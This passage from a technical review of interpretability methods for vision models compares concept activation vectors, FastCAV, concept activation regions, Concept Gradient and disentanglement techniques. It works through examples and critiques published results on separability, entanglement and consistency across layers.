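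The researchers tested Pattern-CAVs on images where they controlled the concept: skin lesions with a printed timestamp, hand X-rays with increased brightness, and computer-generated birds with interchangeable parts. They made a version of each image with the concept and one without, and took the difference between their activations as the true direction. Across all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, the Pattern-CAV was closer to this direction than the CAV from a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that maximizes the margin between groups. The SVM's CAV was better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

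This measure is close to what a Pattern-CAV computes, because the average of paired differences is a difference of averages. Tests of the vectors in use provide more independent evidence. In the bird dataset, one part defined each of the ten classes and all other parts were random, so the network had to use that part. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the average TCAV score of the defining parts was as far from the neutral 0.5 as possible with Pattern-CAVs, but closer to 0.5 with classifier CAVs. For ResNet18, all methods reached the maximum distance. However, distance from 0.5 doesn't distinguish a score of 0 from a score of 1, and the bird test includes only concepts that matter, so it cannot show whether Pattern-CAVs avoid marking irrelevant concepts as important.

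Pahde and colleagues also used CAVs to correct networks that had learned to rely on the timestamp. They retrained each network with a penalty on its squared sensitivity along the CAV, then added a timestamp to every test image. With a Pattern-CAV, ResNet18's accuracy on these images rose from 54% to 73%, compared with 60% for the best classifier CAV. But its accuracy on images without timestamps fell from 84% to 76%, while the classifier CAVs lowered it by at most two points. In VGG16, a heatmap method placed 62% of the evidence on the timestamp before correction, 54% after correction with the best classifier CAV and 26% with the Pattern-CAV. In EfficientNet-B0, the share fell only from 55% to 52%.

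Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, later included this correction method in an independent comparison that used few training images and very strong shortcuts. A different method, which adds edited images to the training data, was the most consistently effective. The CAV-based methods also need labels for which images contain the shortcut, which are rarely available in practice.

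A Pattern-CAV is accurate only if everything else that varies is unrelated to the concept. Suppose, in the example, e averages 0.5 when t = +1 and −0.5 when t = −1. The group averages are then (1.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5), and their difference points along (3, 1). If the class score is the second activation, every sensitivity is now positive and the TCAV score is 1, although changing t alone still has no effect on the class score. Photographs often contain such correlations, since related concepts tend to appear together (see "Concept vectors that mix concepts, change between layers or depend on position").

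Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier CAVs for detecting a concept. They expect these to work better in post-hoc CBMs, where the bottleneck needs accurate concept readings and the label head can adjust to the vectors' directions.

### FastCAV and the effect of new random images

In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) sought a faster calculation and arrived at nearly the same vector as the Pattern-CAV. FastCAV points from the average of all the images, with and without the concept, to the average of the concept images. This is the same direction as the difference between the two group averages, because the overall average lies on the line between them. Schnoor and colleagues note that when the groups are the same size, the FastCAV vector is exactly half the Pattern-CAV before normalization. They also show that ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights,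 gives approximately the same direction if the penalty is strong.

Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with SVMs on eight networks trained on ImageNet, using 60 concept images and 60 random images for each vector. The SVM calculations were too slow to finish on one network. On the other seven, FastCAV was 46 times as fast on average and about as accurate. The table shows results for three of those seven. Its last two columns give the average cosine between vectors that the same method produced for the same concept with different random images.

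| Network | FastCAV and SVM | FastCAV, new random images | SVM, new random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| ResNet50 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

An SVM vector was thus usually more similar to a FastCAV vector than to another SVM vector fitted with different random images. The SVM's instability comes partly from randomness in its fitting procedure. FastCAV is more stable partly because the average of the concept images stays fixed.

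This instability may also explain some of the low cosines between the ADE20k and Pascal vectors. Comparing CAVs from two halves of the same dataset would help separate the effect of unstable fitting from the effect of different photographs.

The number of dimensions is probably one reason FastCAV and the SVM agree closely, while Pahde and colleagues found differences. In every network, the layers that Schmalwasser and colleagues used averaged more than 100,000 activations, and 120 images contain little information about how so many activations vary together. The SVM can then make little use of correlations to cancel noise, so its direction stays close to the difference of the averages. With more images or fewer activations, the two directions can differ more.

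### A steering test in vision-language models

If a vector represents the direction in which a concept changes the activations, moving the activations along it should change the model's answers. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, tested this on three models that answer questions about images. They made one set of vectors for six colours by training probes, here linear classifiers that also learn which parts of the image to weight most. They made a second set by averaging the activations for each colour and subtracting the overall average.

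They then tried to make the models see a different colour, such as a blue rose in place of a red one. For each part of the image, with activations h, they replaced the component along the original colour's vector v_A with an equal component along the new colour's vector v_B:

h′ = h − (h · v_A) v_A + (h · v_A) v_B

The test used 60 real photographs, ten for each colour, and 300 colour changes. A change counted as successful if the model named the new colour when asked about the object.

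| Vectors | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Probes, restricted to a few shared directions | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Averages | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

Savietto and colleagues conclude that unrestricted probes learn shortcuts that separate the training images without matching the model's own representation. The results are consistent with a difference between directions that separate images and directions that change the concept, but the experiment does not isolate that difference. The probes learned from artificial scenes with several objects, while the averages came from artificial images with only one. The size of each change also depends on the reading along v_A, so a probe vector with small readings produces small changes. Some failures may therefore have occurred because the change was too small rather than because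 the direction was wrong.

In a harder test on artificial scenes, the model had to report a new combination of colour and shape, stop reporting the old one and leave another object unaffected. Probes succeeded in at most 2.0% of cases. Averages succeeded in 78.1% for Qwen and 75.3% for Gemma. For InternVL, averages succeeded in only 35.9%, and the restricted probes did better, at 46.8%.

*Line of Sight* (2025) also uses differences of averages to steer vision-language models, on the grounds that probes often find features with no causal role. Studies of language models qualify this preference. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) shows that the two groups' activations can overlap considerably along the difference of averages even when a linear classifier separates them well. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), covariance within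 the groups tilts the best probe away from the difference of averages, as in Fisher's formula. Whether a direction between this probe and the difference of averages steers better than the difference of averages itself depends on the concept, the layer, the texts and how the activations are changed.

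## Concepts that no single direction captures

Better examples and a better fitting rule can improve a concept vector only if some direction represents the concept. Some concepts have no such direction, and others have different directions in different kinds of image.

### Separable classes, inseparable stripes

Training teaches a network to separate its classes, but not the concepts that several classes share. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, illustrate this with tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the images of each class form a tight cluster:

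| Class | Activations | Striped |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | yes |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | yes |
| Lion | (1, −1) | no |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | no |

If each class's weight vector equals that class's point in the table, every image scores 2 for its own class and 0 or −2 for the others, so the network classifies every image correctly. But no straight line separates the striped animals from the rest. The point (0, 0) is midway between tigers and zebras and also midway between lions and cows, so it would have to lie on both sides of such a line.

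The example works because all four clusters lie in one plane. If they were at the corners of a tetrahedron, a flat boundary could divide them into any two groups. A layer with thousands of activations has enough dimensions for such an arrangement, even with many classes. The example shows that separable classes do not guarantee separable concepts, but it does not show how often concepts fail to be separable.

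### Regions instead of vectors

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace linear separability with a smoothness assumption. Under this assumption, activation space splits into one region where the concept is mostly present and another where it is mostly absent. Two points close together in a densely populated area belong to the same region. The boundary between the regions can be flat but does not have to be.

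The method measures closeness with a kernel, a function that is large for nearby points and small for distant ones. The usual choice for points p and q is

κ(p, q) = exp(−γ²‖p − q‖²)

where γ controls how quickly closeness fades with distance. The concept density at p is the average closeness to the examples with the concept minus the average closeness to those without it:

ρ(p) = average of κ(p, q) over examples with the concept − average of κ(p, q) over examples without it

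With γ = 1 and the four clusters above as examples, the density is 0.48 at tigers and zebras, −0.48 at lions and cows, and 0 at the centre. Its sign identifies stripes correctly in all four classes.

Computing the density requires comparing each new image with every example. To save time, Crabbé and van der Schaar use the same kernel to fit a support vector classifier, which usually keeps only some of the examples. The concept activation region (CAR) is the set of points where this classifier predicts the concept. Because the kernel depends only on distances, rotating the activation space does not change the result.

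The region's boundary can curve, so it has no single normal to serve as a CAV. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore replace the TCAV score with a count of images:

TCAR score = (number of class images inside the region) / (number of class images)

### How regions compared with CAVs

They tested regions on three networks. The first recognized handwritten digits from MNIST, with concepts such as "loop" and "curvature". The second distinguished normal from abnormal heartbeats in electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings. The third, an Inception-v3, identified bird species, and its concepts were the same 112 attributes as in the CBM experiments. For each concept, they trained a kernel classifier and a linear classifier on 200 examples with the concept and 200 without, then tested both on 100 new examples.

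The kernel classifier was substantially more accurate than the linear one, especially in deeper layers. Its average accuracy was 93% in the second-to-last layer of the bird network. Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute the linear classifier's difficulty in deeper layers to those layers having fewer activations, which makes flat boundaries harder to find. That explanation fits the bird network less well, because its second-to-last layer has 2,048 activations, and a flat boundary can almost always separate 400 examples in that many dimensions. The linear classifier's errors on new birds could come from overfitting, even if a good flat boundary exists.

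They then compared both scores with the true share of each class's images that show the concept. The table gives the correlations.

| Dataset | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| ECG | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

This comparison favours TCAR because TCAR itself estimates that share. If the concept classifier is accurate, the correlation will be high whether or not the network uses the concept. TCAV instead measures whether a small step towards the concept would raise the class score, which can happen even if the class's images lack the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar count TCAV's link between yellow wings and American crows as an error, but the fact that crows lack yellow wings does not show how the network would respond to yellow wings.

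### Relations between factors

Some concepts are relations between scene factors. Suppose a picture contains two squares, each red or blue, and write a and b for their colours, with values −1 and +1. If the activations are (a, b), colour adds perfectly and a linear classifier can read the colour of either square. To detect "same colour", it would need weights w_1 and w_2 and a constant k such that

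w_1·a + w_2·b + k

is positive when a = b and negative otherwise. Adding the two cases with a = b gives 2k, so k must be positive. Adding the other two cases also gives 2k, so k must be negative. No choice of weights can meet both conditions.

A larger layer does not help as long as the factors add. If the activations are F(a, b) = u(a) + v(b), where u and v can have any number of dimensions, then

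F(+1, +1) + F(−1, −1) = F(+1, −1) + F(−1, +1)

because both sides contain the same four terms. The matching and mismatched pairs therefore have the same midpoint, as in the stripes example, but here the clusters cannot form a tetrahedron. The argument also extends to more colours. With three, the matching pairs have the same sum as the pairs red–blue, blue–green and green–red.

In the earlier example with activations (a, b, g·ab), the third activation contains an interaction whose sign shows whether the colours match. A larger g makes this sign easier to read reliably. If the third activation also has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the classifier is right 84% of the time for g = 0.1 and almost always for g = 0.3.

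Additivity thus makes "red" easy to represent but prevents a linear readout from detecting "same colour". The same restriction causes leakage when a CBM has a linear label head. Some relations can still be detected linearly. If the activations a and b are the heights of two objects, a linear readout can detect "the first is taller", because the boundary a − b = 0 is flat. It can't detect "equally tall", because those pairs lie in a narrow strip with unequal heights on both sides.

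### Concept gradients and boundary vectors

Bai and colleagues build the non-linear concept model for Concept Gradient by copying the network and retraining the copy's last layer to predict concepts. They then add one earlier layer at a time to the retraining, until accuracy on held-out images stops improving.

Many small changes to the activations can raise the concept model's output by the same amount. For example, some change only the colour, while others also change the shape. Concept Gradient takes the shortest such change and measures how quickly the class score changes along it. Unlike a CAV, the direction of this change can differ from image to image.

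Bai and colleagues tested this on a small network with two inputs between −1.65 and 1.65. Each concept was the sine of a constant times one input, and the target was 0.36 times the first concept plus 0.23 times the second. The mean squared error in estimating these two coefficients was 0.0036 for Concept Gradient and between 0.035 and 0.066 for CAVs from three hidden layers. Both sines rise throughout the range, so a single threshold on the input separates high concept values from low ones, although Bai and colleagues present the result as a failure of linear separability. The concepts do not rise at a constant rate, however, and the second rises about 19 times as fast in the middle of the range as at the ends.

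In a test on bird photographs, Concept Gradient and TCAV each ranked 112 attributes by importance. Concept Gradient placed 98% of the bird's own attributes in the top 30 for all three networks tested, while TCAV placed 61% to 73% there. A random ranking would place 27%. This benchmark has the same weakness as TCAR's, because an attribute can be present in the picture without influencing the prediction.

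A variant that calculates all the concepts' effects jointly found only 31% of the attributes. Bai and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network whose output is x_0 + x_1 and two concepts, c_0 = x_0 and c_1 = x_0 + 0.1·x_1. The effects of c_0 and c_1 are 1 and about 1.09 when calculated separately, but −9 and 10 when calculated jointly, because raising c_0 while keeping c_1 fixed requires a large decrease in x_1. They prefer the separate calculation because it agrees better with human labels, but those labels record which attributes are present, so they cannot show which version describes the network better.

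Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, still uses a single vector but fits it to the boundary between two concepts. The method pairs neighbouring activations from opposite sides of the boundary, takes the difference within each pair, and looks for the vector most similar to all these differences. In a small digit classifier, moving along boundary vectors raised the target digit's score faster than moving along CAVs for almost every pair of digits.

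Walker also reports that boundary vectors add up more consistently, so that the vector from 3 to 2 plus the vector from 2 to 1 resembles the vector from 3 to 1. This is weak evidence that boundary vectors capture meaning, because differences between group averages add up exactly by definition. The digits are also the classes the network was trained to separate.

Boundary vectors still assume that a concept is linearly separable and that one vector can capture most of it. In the stripes example, the differences between neighbouring clusters point along (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). These differences cancel out, so the method finds no preferred direction.

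### One number, several directions

A concept can also have a clear direction within each kind of picture but no common direction across them. *Do vision models know that three is three?* tested this in 46 vision models, including CLIP, SigLIP, DINO and ordinary supervised networks. It examined ten changes, including "two" to "three" and "clean" to "dirty", and divided the images for each concept into groups called regimes. For numbers, these were handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered objects and dots, with 100 images per number in each.

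Within each regime, they paired images of two with images of three to minimize the total distance between paired activations. The regime's direction was the average difference within these pairs. They then measured the cosine between this direction and the differences within individual pairs, either from the same regime (leaving the tested pair out of the average) or from another one. They counted a result as significant if the alignment was clearly better than for random pairs of images.

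Directions were significant in 99.1% of 2,530 tests within a regime, but in only 52.2% of 13,984 tests across regimes. The last column below gives Kendall's rank correlation between the two kinds of alignment across models.

| Change | Significant across regimes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 99.3% | 0.89 |
| Young to old | 94.6% | 0.53 |
| Foggy to sunny | 85.5% | 0.77 |
| Ancient to modern | 81.7% | 0.57 |
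| Bright to dark | 77.2% | 0.79 |
| Ripe to unripe | 68.5% | 0.38 |
| Clean to dirty | 51.8% | 0.59 |
| Two to three | 46.9% | 0.68 |
| Cooked to raw | 44.7% | 0.51 |
| Dry to wet | 18.3% | 0.52 |

The researchers suggest that directions transfer well when the visual cue stays the same. A horse has much the same shape in a photograph and a sketch, but three fingers look nothing like the digit 3.

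In a supervised vision transformer, average cosines were 0.45 to 0.59 within regimes, but eight of the twelve cross-regime results were no better than the random baseline. The researchers call this pattern fragmented linearity. In a CLIP model, all twelve cross-regime results were significant, but the cosines were only 0.08 to 0.29, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within regimes. In a SigLIP model, cross-regime cosines were 0.17 to 0.54.

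A significant result can therefore still mean weak alignment. In CLIP, the direction found with dots had an average cosine of 0.17 with the differences between digits, compared with 0.66 for the direction found with digits. Scatter among the digit pairs lowers both figures, so dividing 0.17 by 0.66 gives a rough estimate of the cosine between the two directions. The result is 0.26, so they are far from parallel.

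The near-universal result within regimes is also weaker than it seems, because pairwise differences between two groups of images tend to point the same way whenever the groups have clearly different averages. If the pairs shared exactly one direction, the cosines would be 1, although imperfect matching of the pairs lowers the measured values.

Models with stronger alignment within regimes generally had stronger alignment across them too. The researchers see this as a sign that separate representations gradually merge, but they do not claim that one causes the other, and the models also differ in training data and method. In models with better cross-regime alignment, the direction from one regime classified images from another more accurately, though setting the threshold required five labelled images per value from the new regime.

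A flat boundary can separate "two" from "three" despite this fragmentation. Let t be −1 for "two" and +1 for "three", and suppose the activations are (t, 0) for digits and (0, t) for fingers. The direction (1, 1) separates two from three for both digits and fingers, but the shift from two to three for digits is perpendicular to the shift for fingers. Moving a digit image's activation along (1, 1) therefore also adds the change that belongs to fingers. Like the clusters of per-image vectors for "car", these results are evidence against a single direction, but they do not rule out a single boundary.

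### Where linear probes succeed

Linear probes work well for some concepts in current models. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to make images that differ in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian is present. They tested five models with fewer than four billion parameters, one in two versions. Each model combines a vision network with a language model that answers questions about the image.

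In the middle and late layers of the vision networks, probes detected pedestrians and traffic barrels almost perfectly at 5 to 20 metres, but less well at 30 to 50 metres. They also predicted counts from zero to four fairly well. In Ovis2.5, accuracy for counting pedestrians at 10 metres rose from 67.6% to 87.8% within a few middle layers of the language model, on a scale where guessing gives 0%.

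The probes did worse on spatial concepts. When Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the vision network's activations over the whole image, the probes could hardly identify which of a truck's two indicators was lit. Averaging the left and right parts separately raised the rescaled accuracy at 5 metres to about 85% in Ovis2.5 and 73% in Qwen3-VL, so the information was in the arrangement of activations across the image. In the language model, the accuracy of even the probes on averaged activations rose from about 10% to 90% within one or two layers at short distances. Probes on averaged activations did poorly throughout at identifying the direction a pedestrian was facing.

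For presence and count, probes trained on simulated scenes also worked well on real photographs in most cases. Theodoridis and colleagues then added the probes' directions to the activations while the models described a picture. In their examples, a pedestrian disappeared from the description, or one traffic barrel became two, while most of the rest stayed accurate. This is evidence that the models use these directions, which the probes' accuracy alone would not show. The method did not work for orientation.

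### Readable but unused

A flexible classifier may find a concept that the network never uses. Early layers retain much of the image, so with enough examples the classifier could learn almost any visible concept from their activations. The TCAR score cannot reveal this problem because it depends only on where a class's images lie in activation space. Suppose the activations are (c, z), the class score equals z, and the concept c is present in 90% of the class's images. With an accurate concept classifier, the TCAR score is 0.9, although changing c never changes the class score.

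The objection is especially strong in the second-to-last layer, where Crabbé and van der Schaar calculated their TCAR scores. Only a linear layer follows, and Theodoridis and colleagues note that information still encoded non-linearly at that stage cannot influence the output. In the stripes example, any class score has the same average over the two striped clusters as over the other two, so no class score can depend on stripes as such, even though the kernel classifier recognizes them perfectly.

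The medical example of Crabbé and van der Schaar has a related weakness. They trained a network on records of men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it. The network's inputs included the two scores from which doctors calculate the cancer's grade. Linear classifiers then recognized five cancer grades in the network's activations with 90% to 100% accuracy. The researchers concluded that the network had discovered the grades by itself, but it may simply have preserved the two scores. Because the classifiers were linear, the example also does not show a need for curved regions.

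The smoothness assumption limits the classifier's flexibility, and the classifier must also succeed on new examples. These requirements guard against memorized labels, but a classifier can meet them for a concept the model does not use. Restricting the classifier to flat boundaries does not solve this problem either, because a linear classifier reads c perfectly in the example with activations (c, z). Theodoridis and colleagues also found cases, which they call "cognitive failures", where a linear probe could read the correct answer from a model's activations but the model still answered wrongly.

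A stronger reply is to include the class score in the measurement, as Bai and colleagues do. Crabbé and van der Schaar offer a similar option, which replaces the CAV in TCAV's sensitivity with the gradient of the concept density at each image. With a linear kernel, this gradient is the same everywhere and equals the difference between the group averages, which is the Pattern-CAV. Crabbé and van der Schaar's published comparison with TCAV uses the TCAR score instead of this gradient-based option.

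Including the class score only partly answers the objection. Bai and colleagues warn that if a layer contains redundant information, the concept model and the class score may rely on different parts of the layer. Suppose two activations both equal c, but the class score uses only the first and the concept model uses only the second. Concept Gradient is then zero, although the class score depends entirely on c. They recommend using the latest layer that still predicts the concept accurately, because later layers should contain less redundant information.

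Changing the activations and observing the output is a more direct test, but a curved region does not determine which change to make. From the tiger cluster at (1, 1), moving towards either the lions or the cows leaves the striped region. The density falls fastest along the diagonal between these two directions, which leads to (0, 0), where there are no images of any of the four animals.

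## Concept vectors that mix concepts, change between layers or depend on position

A direction can separate a concept's examples well and still mean something different from its label. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut, Noble and Gal study three ways this happens to CAVs. A CAV may have no counterpart in the next layer, respond to other concepts as well (entanglement), or respond to its concept mainly in one part of the image. They tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and small networks trained on Elements, a dataset of artificial pictures.

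### The Elements dataset

Each Elements picture contains four objects that vary in colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position. The standard version has six colours, five shapes and three textures. Every combination of two or three of these concepts, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", is a class, so one picture can belong to several classes. A simpler version with three colours and four shapes has 69 classes.

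The researchers define the classes, so they know which concepts determine each one. A network with six convolutional layers reached 99.98% accuracy on new pictures from the standard version. Nicolson and colleagues argue that a network this accurate must use the concepts as the class definitions do. This inference holds only if no other concept in the pictures can substitute for a defining one, which is not the case in one of their experiments.

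### One concept in two layers

Let a be the activations in an earlier layer and T(a) the activations that follow from them in a later layer. A vector u in the earlier layer and a vector v in the later layer are consistent if, for every input,

T(a + u) = T(a) + v

A step along u in the earlier layer must therefore have exactly the same effect as a step along v in the later one.

Most image classifiers contain ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero. Because of these units, there may be no single v that matches for every image. Suppose a unit's input is −1 for one image and 1 for another. Adding 0.5 to both inputs leaves the first output at 0 but raises the second from 1 to 1.5, so the matching entry of v would have to be 0 for the first image and 0.5 for the second.

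More generally, Nicolson and colleagues prove that consistent vectors exist only if T is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with every step along u. A function that stays constant along u also counts as repeating, so T can be non-linear in other directions. For example, a layer that turns (x, y) into (x, max(0, y)) passes on a step of (1, 0) unchanged. But a CAV usually changes thousands of activations at once, and it is unlikely to avoid every ReLU that switches on or off.

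A concept can also be exactly additive in one layer but not in the next. If it shifts the earlier layer's activations by u in every image, it shifts the later layer's activations by T(a + u) − T(a), which can differ from image to image.

To measure how far two vectors are from matching, Nicolson and colleagues calculate the consistency error:

‖T(a + u) − (T(a) + v)‖

They scaled each step to 1% of the average length of the layer's activations. For "striped" in the ResNet-50, CAVs trained separately in two layers had a smaller error than CAVs trained on random images. Adjusting v to minimize the error reduced it further, but not to zero. So there seems to be no perfect match between these layers, and the usual way of fitting CAVs does not find the best available match.

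A linear example shows how the fitting alone can cause trouble. Suppose an earlier layer has activations (x, y), where x is the concept, y is another factor, and both are −1 or +1. The next layer computes (x, x + y). In both layers, the boundary with the widest margin is the plane where the first activation is zero, so both CAVs are (1, 0). Now let the class score be twice the second activation of the later layer minus the first:

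2(x + y) − x = x + 2y

The gradient is (1, 2) in the earlier layer and (−1, 2) in the later one. The sensitivity to the concept therefore changes from 1 to −1, and the TCAV score drops from 1 to 0. The earlier layer's score is correct, because raising x raises the class score. The later layer does have a consistent vector, (1, 1), which a Pattern-CAV would recover.

### Opposite TCAV results in neighbouring layers

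Nicolson and colleagues found such a contradiction in Elements. For the class "solid red squares", the TCAV score showed a positive influence of the concept "cross" in the fourth convolutional layer and a negative one in the fifth. The shape classifiers were more than 93% accurate in every layer used, so their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either result. In the ResNet-50, "striped" seemed to favour the classes "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but not in earlier ones, although the concept classifiers were more than 96% accurate in every layer tested.

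To see how common such disagreement is, they calculate a layer consistency score, |2(p − 0.5)|, where p is the share of layers in which the TCAV score exceeds the average score for random vectors. The result is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the influence and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.841 for the simple version of Elements and 0.868 for 16 concepts and six classes in eight layers of the ResNet-50. The average would be 0.27 if each of eight layers fell on either side at random, so layers usually agree. But 23% of the scores for Elements and 14% of those for ImageNet were 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

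Nicolson and colleagues suspect that CAVs in different layers represent different parts of a concept. When they generated images to maximize the reading for "car", the images for earlier layers showed box-like shapes and those for later layers showed recognizable sections of cars.

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, try to remove the disagreement by combining a concept's CAVs from several layers into one vector. They compress each layer's CAV to a common size, train a small network to align the compressed versions, and merge them. They then translate the merged vector back into each layer and calculate a TCAV score there. The table shows their results for zebras in GoogLeNet, with the standard deviation across layers in brackets.

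| Concept | Separate CAVs | Merged vector |
|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.783 (0.185) | 0.699 (0.042) |
| Zigzagged | 0.647 (0.232) | 0.503 (0.027) |
| Dotted | 0.463 (0.218) | 0.373 (0.019) |

The TCAV scores are steadier across layers partly because the training objective penalizes their variation. Steady scores can still be wrong. In MobileNetV2, the merged vectors give zigzags a higher score (0.628) than stripes (0.600) for zebras, with very little variation between layers.

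Some differences between layers are also real. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained two VGG-16 networks to classify skin lesions. They added an image of a microscope lens to 40% of the melanoma pictures for one network and to none for the other. When they tested the networks on pictures that included the lens, the early layers of both represented it. The network trained without the lens filtered it out in the last few layers, while the other kept it up to the output. Averaging over layers would blur this difference, which identifies the faulty network.

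### When a vector responds to two concepts

Entanglement is a failure of purity. By the formal definition, a CAV v for one concept is entangled with a second concept if

a⁺ · v > a⁻ · v

for all activations a⁺ from images with the second concept and all a⁻ from images without it. The vector for "red" is thus entangled with "triangle" if its reading is higher for every triangle example than for every example without triangles. Real readings usually overlap, so Nicolson and colleagues also compare their distributions and calculate a similarity matrix, which lists the average cosine between the CAVs of each pair of concepts.

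Networks trained on three versions of the Elements dataset differed in how similar their CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were. In the first version, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely, and the two CAVs showed no positive similarity. In the second, only triangles could be red, and the similarity was slightly positive. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was, and the two CAVs were almost as similar to each other as CAVs for the same concept.

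The link also affected TCAV scores. In the first version, only stripes and triangles scored high across several layers for the class "striped triangles". In the second version, red also scored high. The network made no errors on the 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, and Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably did not use red, so the high score was misleading.

This conclusion needs more evidence. In the second version, every striped red object is a triangle, so a network that detected stripes on anything triangular or red would also make no errors. Pictures of striped red squares would show whether the network relies on red.

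The similarity matrices also contain negative values for concepts that exclude each other, such as red and blue. Nicolson and colleagues interpret these as meaning that the network's vector for "red" also encodes "not blue" and "not green". But the choice of comparison images can produce the same pattern. Suppose k colours are equally common and shift the activations by equal amounts along perpendicular directions. The average activation for red images minus the average for random images is then red's shift minus the mean of all the shifts. Two such vectors for different colours have a cosine of −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. The measured negative values were also closer to zero in the version with more colours.

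The cosine between two concept vectors is also an imperfect test of entanglement. In the earlier example, where a shifts the activations along (1, 0) and b shifts them along (1, 1), the pure vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1) have a cosine of −0.71, even though each responds to only one concept. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet the reading along (1, 0) depends on both concepts.

### Correlated examples and shared representations

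The vectors for "red" and "triangle" can be similar for two reasons. One is that the concepts are correlated in the probe images, as with the earlier "striped" vector that also responded to close-ups. If all the red examples are triangles and the comparison images contain neither concept, the CAV for "red" also points towards "triangle". "Red" can then get a high TCAV score for a class that depends only on triangles. Comparing red objects of all shapes with objects of the same shapes in other colours avoids this.

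The other cause is a shared representation in the network. If red and triangle always occur together in training, training does not require the network to distinguish them, and a single activation may respond to both. Better probe images cannot separate the concepts in that layer. Attributing the class score to red is correct in this case, because a red square would also raise the score.

The third version of Elements cannot distinguish between these causes, because its probe images follow the same rule as its training images. The examples of "red" and "triangle" are all pictures of red triangles, so the two CAVs would be similar even if the network represented the concepts separately. In the ResNet-50, the CAV for "sidewalk" was most similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Nicolson and colleagues note that many of the hedge examples show a path or road beside the hedge.

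Rane and colleagues isolated the effect of correlated test images by using a concept that the network could not have learned. They tested the clean skin-lesion network on nine sets of images in which the correlation between melanoma and the microscope lens rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The lens's correct share of total importance in the last two layers was zero. The share that linear probes gave it rose to as much as 12%, and CAV-based scores remained high throughout. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that probes identify concepts about equally well until the correlation between two concepts reaches 0.5, and then get worse.

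As an alternative, Rane and colleagues calculate how much of the variance in a layer each concept and the class label explain when all are considered together. They assign variance that several of them could explain to the strongest contributor, and also report the share left unexplained. With this method, they attributed less than 1% of the variance in the last two layers of the clean network to the lens.

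This rule can assign too little importance to a weaker concept that the network uses. In simulated images with known concept importances, the method's error in the layer before the output was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is complete disagreement. The best competing method had an error of 0.39.

### Relations that the vectors should preserve

Users may also want concept vectors to reflect how concepts are related. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, expect the vector for "yellow head" to be closer to "yellow neck" than to "green tail". They compare two sets of concept vectors by counting how many of each concept's nearest neighbours are the same in both.

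In coloured MNIST, where each digit always has its own colour, every CAV for a digit was closest to the CAV for its colour. This is an easy test because a digit and its colour appear in exactly the same images. On bird photographs and on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, the CAVs' neighbours changed considerably when Raman and colleagues retrained from another random starting point or slightly altered the data. Vectors from concept embedding models were unstable too.

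They then used the neighbours in interventions, where an expert corrects some concepts and their method fills in each remaining concept from the most similar corrected ones. On bird images, finding neighbours with CAVs or concept embeddings lowered the accuracy of species predictions by up to 10%. Choosing neighbours by how often their labels occur together improved accuracy when the expert had corrected between 20% and 80% of the concepts.

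Raman and colleagues therefore count similar vectors for related concepts as a success, whereas in entanglement tests such similarity counts as a possible fault. Similarity helps in guessing a missing concept from the known ones but causes errors in measuring or changing one concept alone.

### Separating concept vectors after training

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, adjust a whole set of concept vectors at once and leave the network unchanged. They start from Pattern-CAVs and minimize

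L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The first term, L_CAV, measures how well the vectors fit the activations. C is a matrix with one unit-length vector per row, so CCᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the second term is zero when all the vectors are perpendicular. α sets the weight of the second term, and users can give extra weight to particular pairs.

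Erogullari and colleagues tested the method on VGG16 and ResNet18, using photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes and computer-generated birds whose beaks and tails were correlated. After 300 rounds of adjustment, the vectors were perpendicular or nearly perpendicular, and on average they separated examples only slightly less well than before. In VGG16, the vector for "pale skin" improved, while the vector for "young" worsened the most. With a very large α, performance fell sharply across the whole set.

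They tested the vectors by moving an image generator's activations to add a necktie to portraits. In their examples, the original vector also added moustaches and glasses, while the adjusted one added mainly the necktie.

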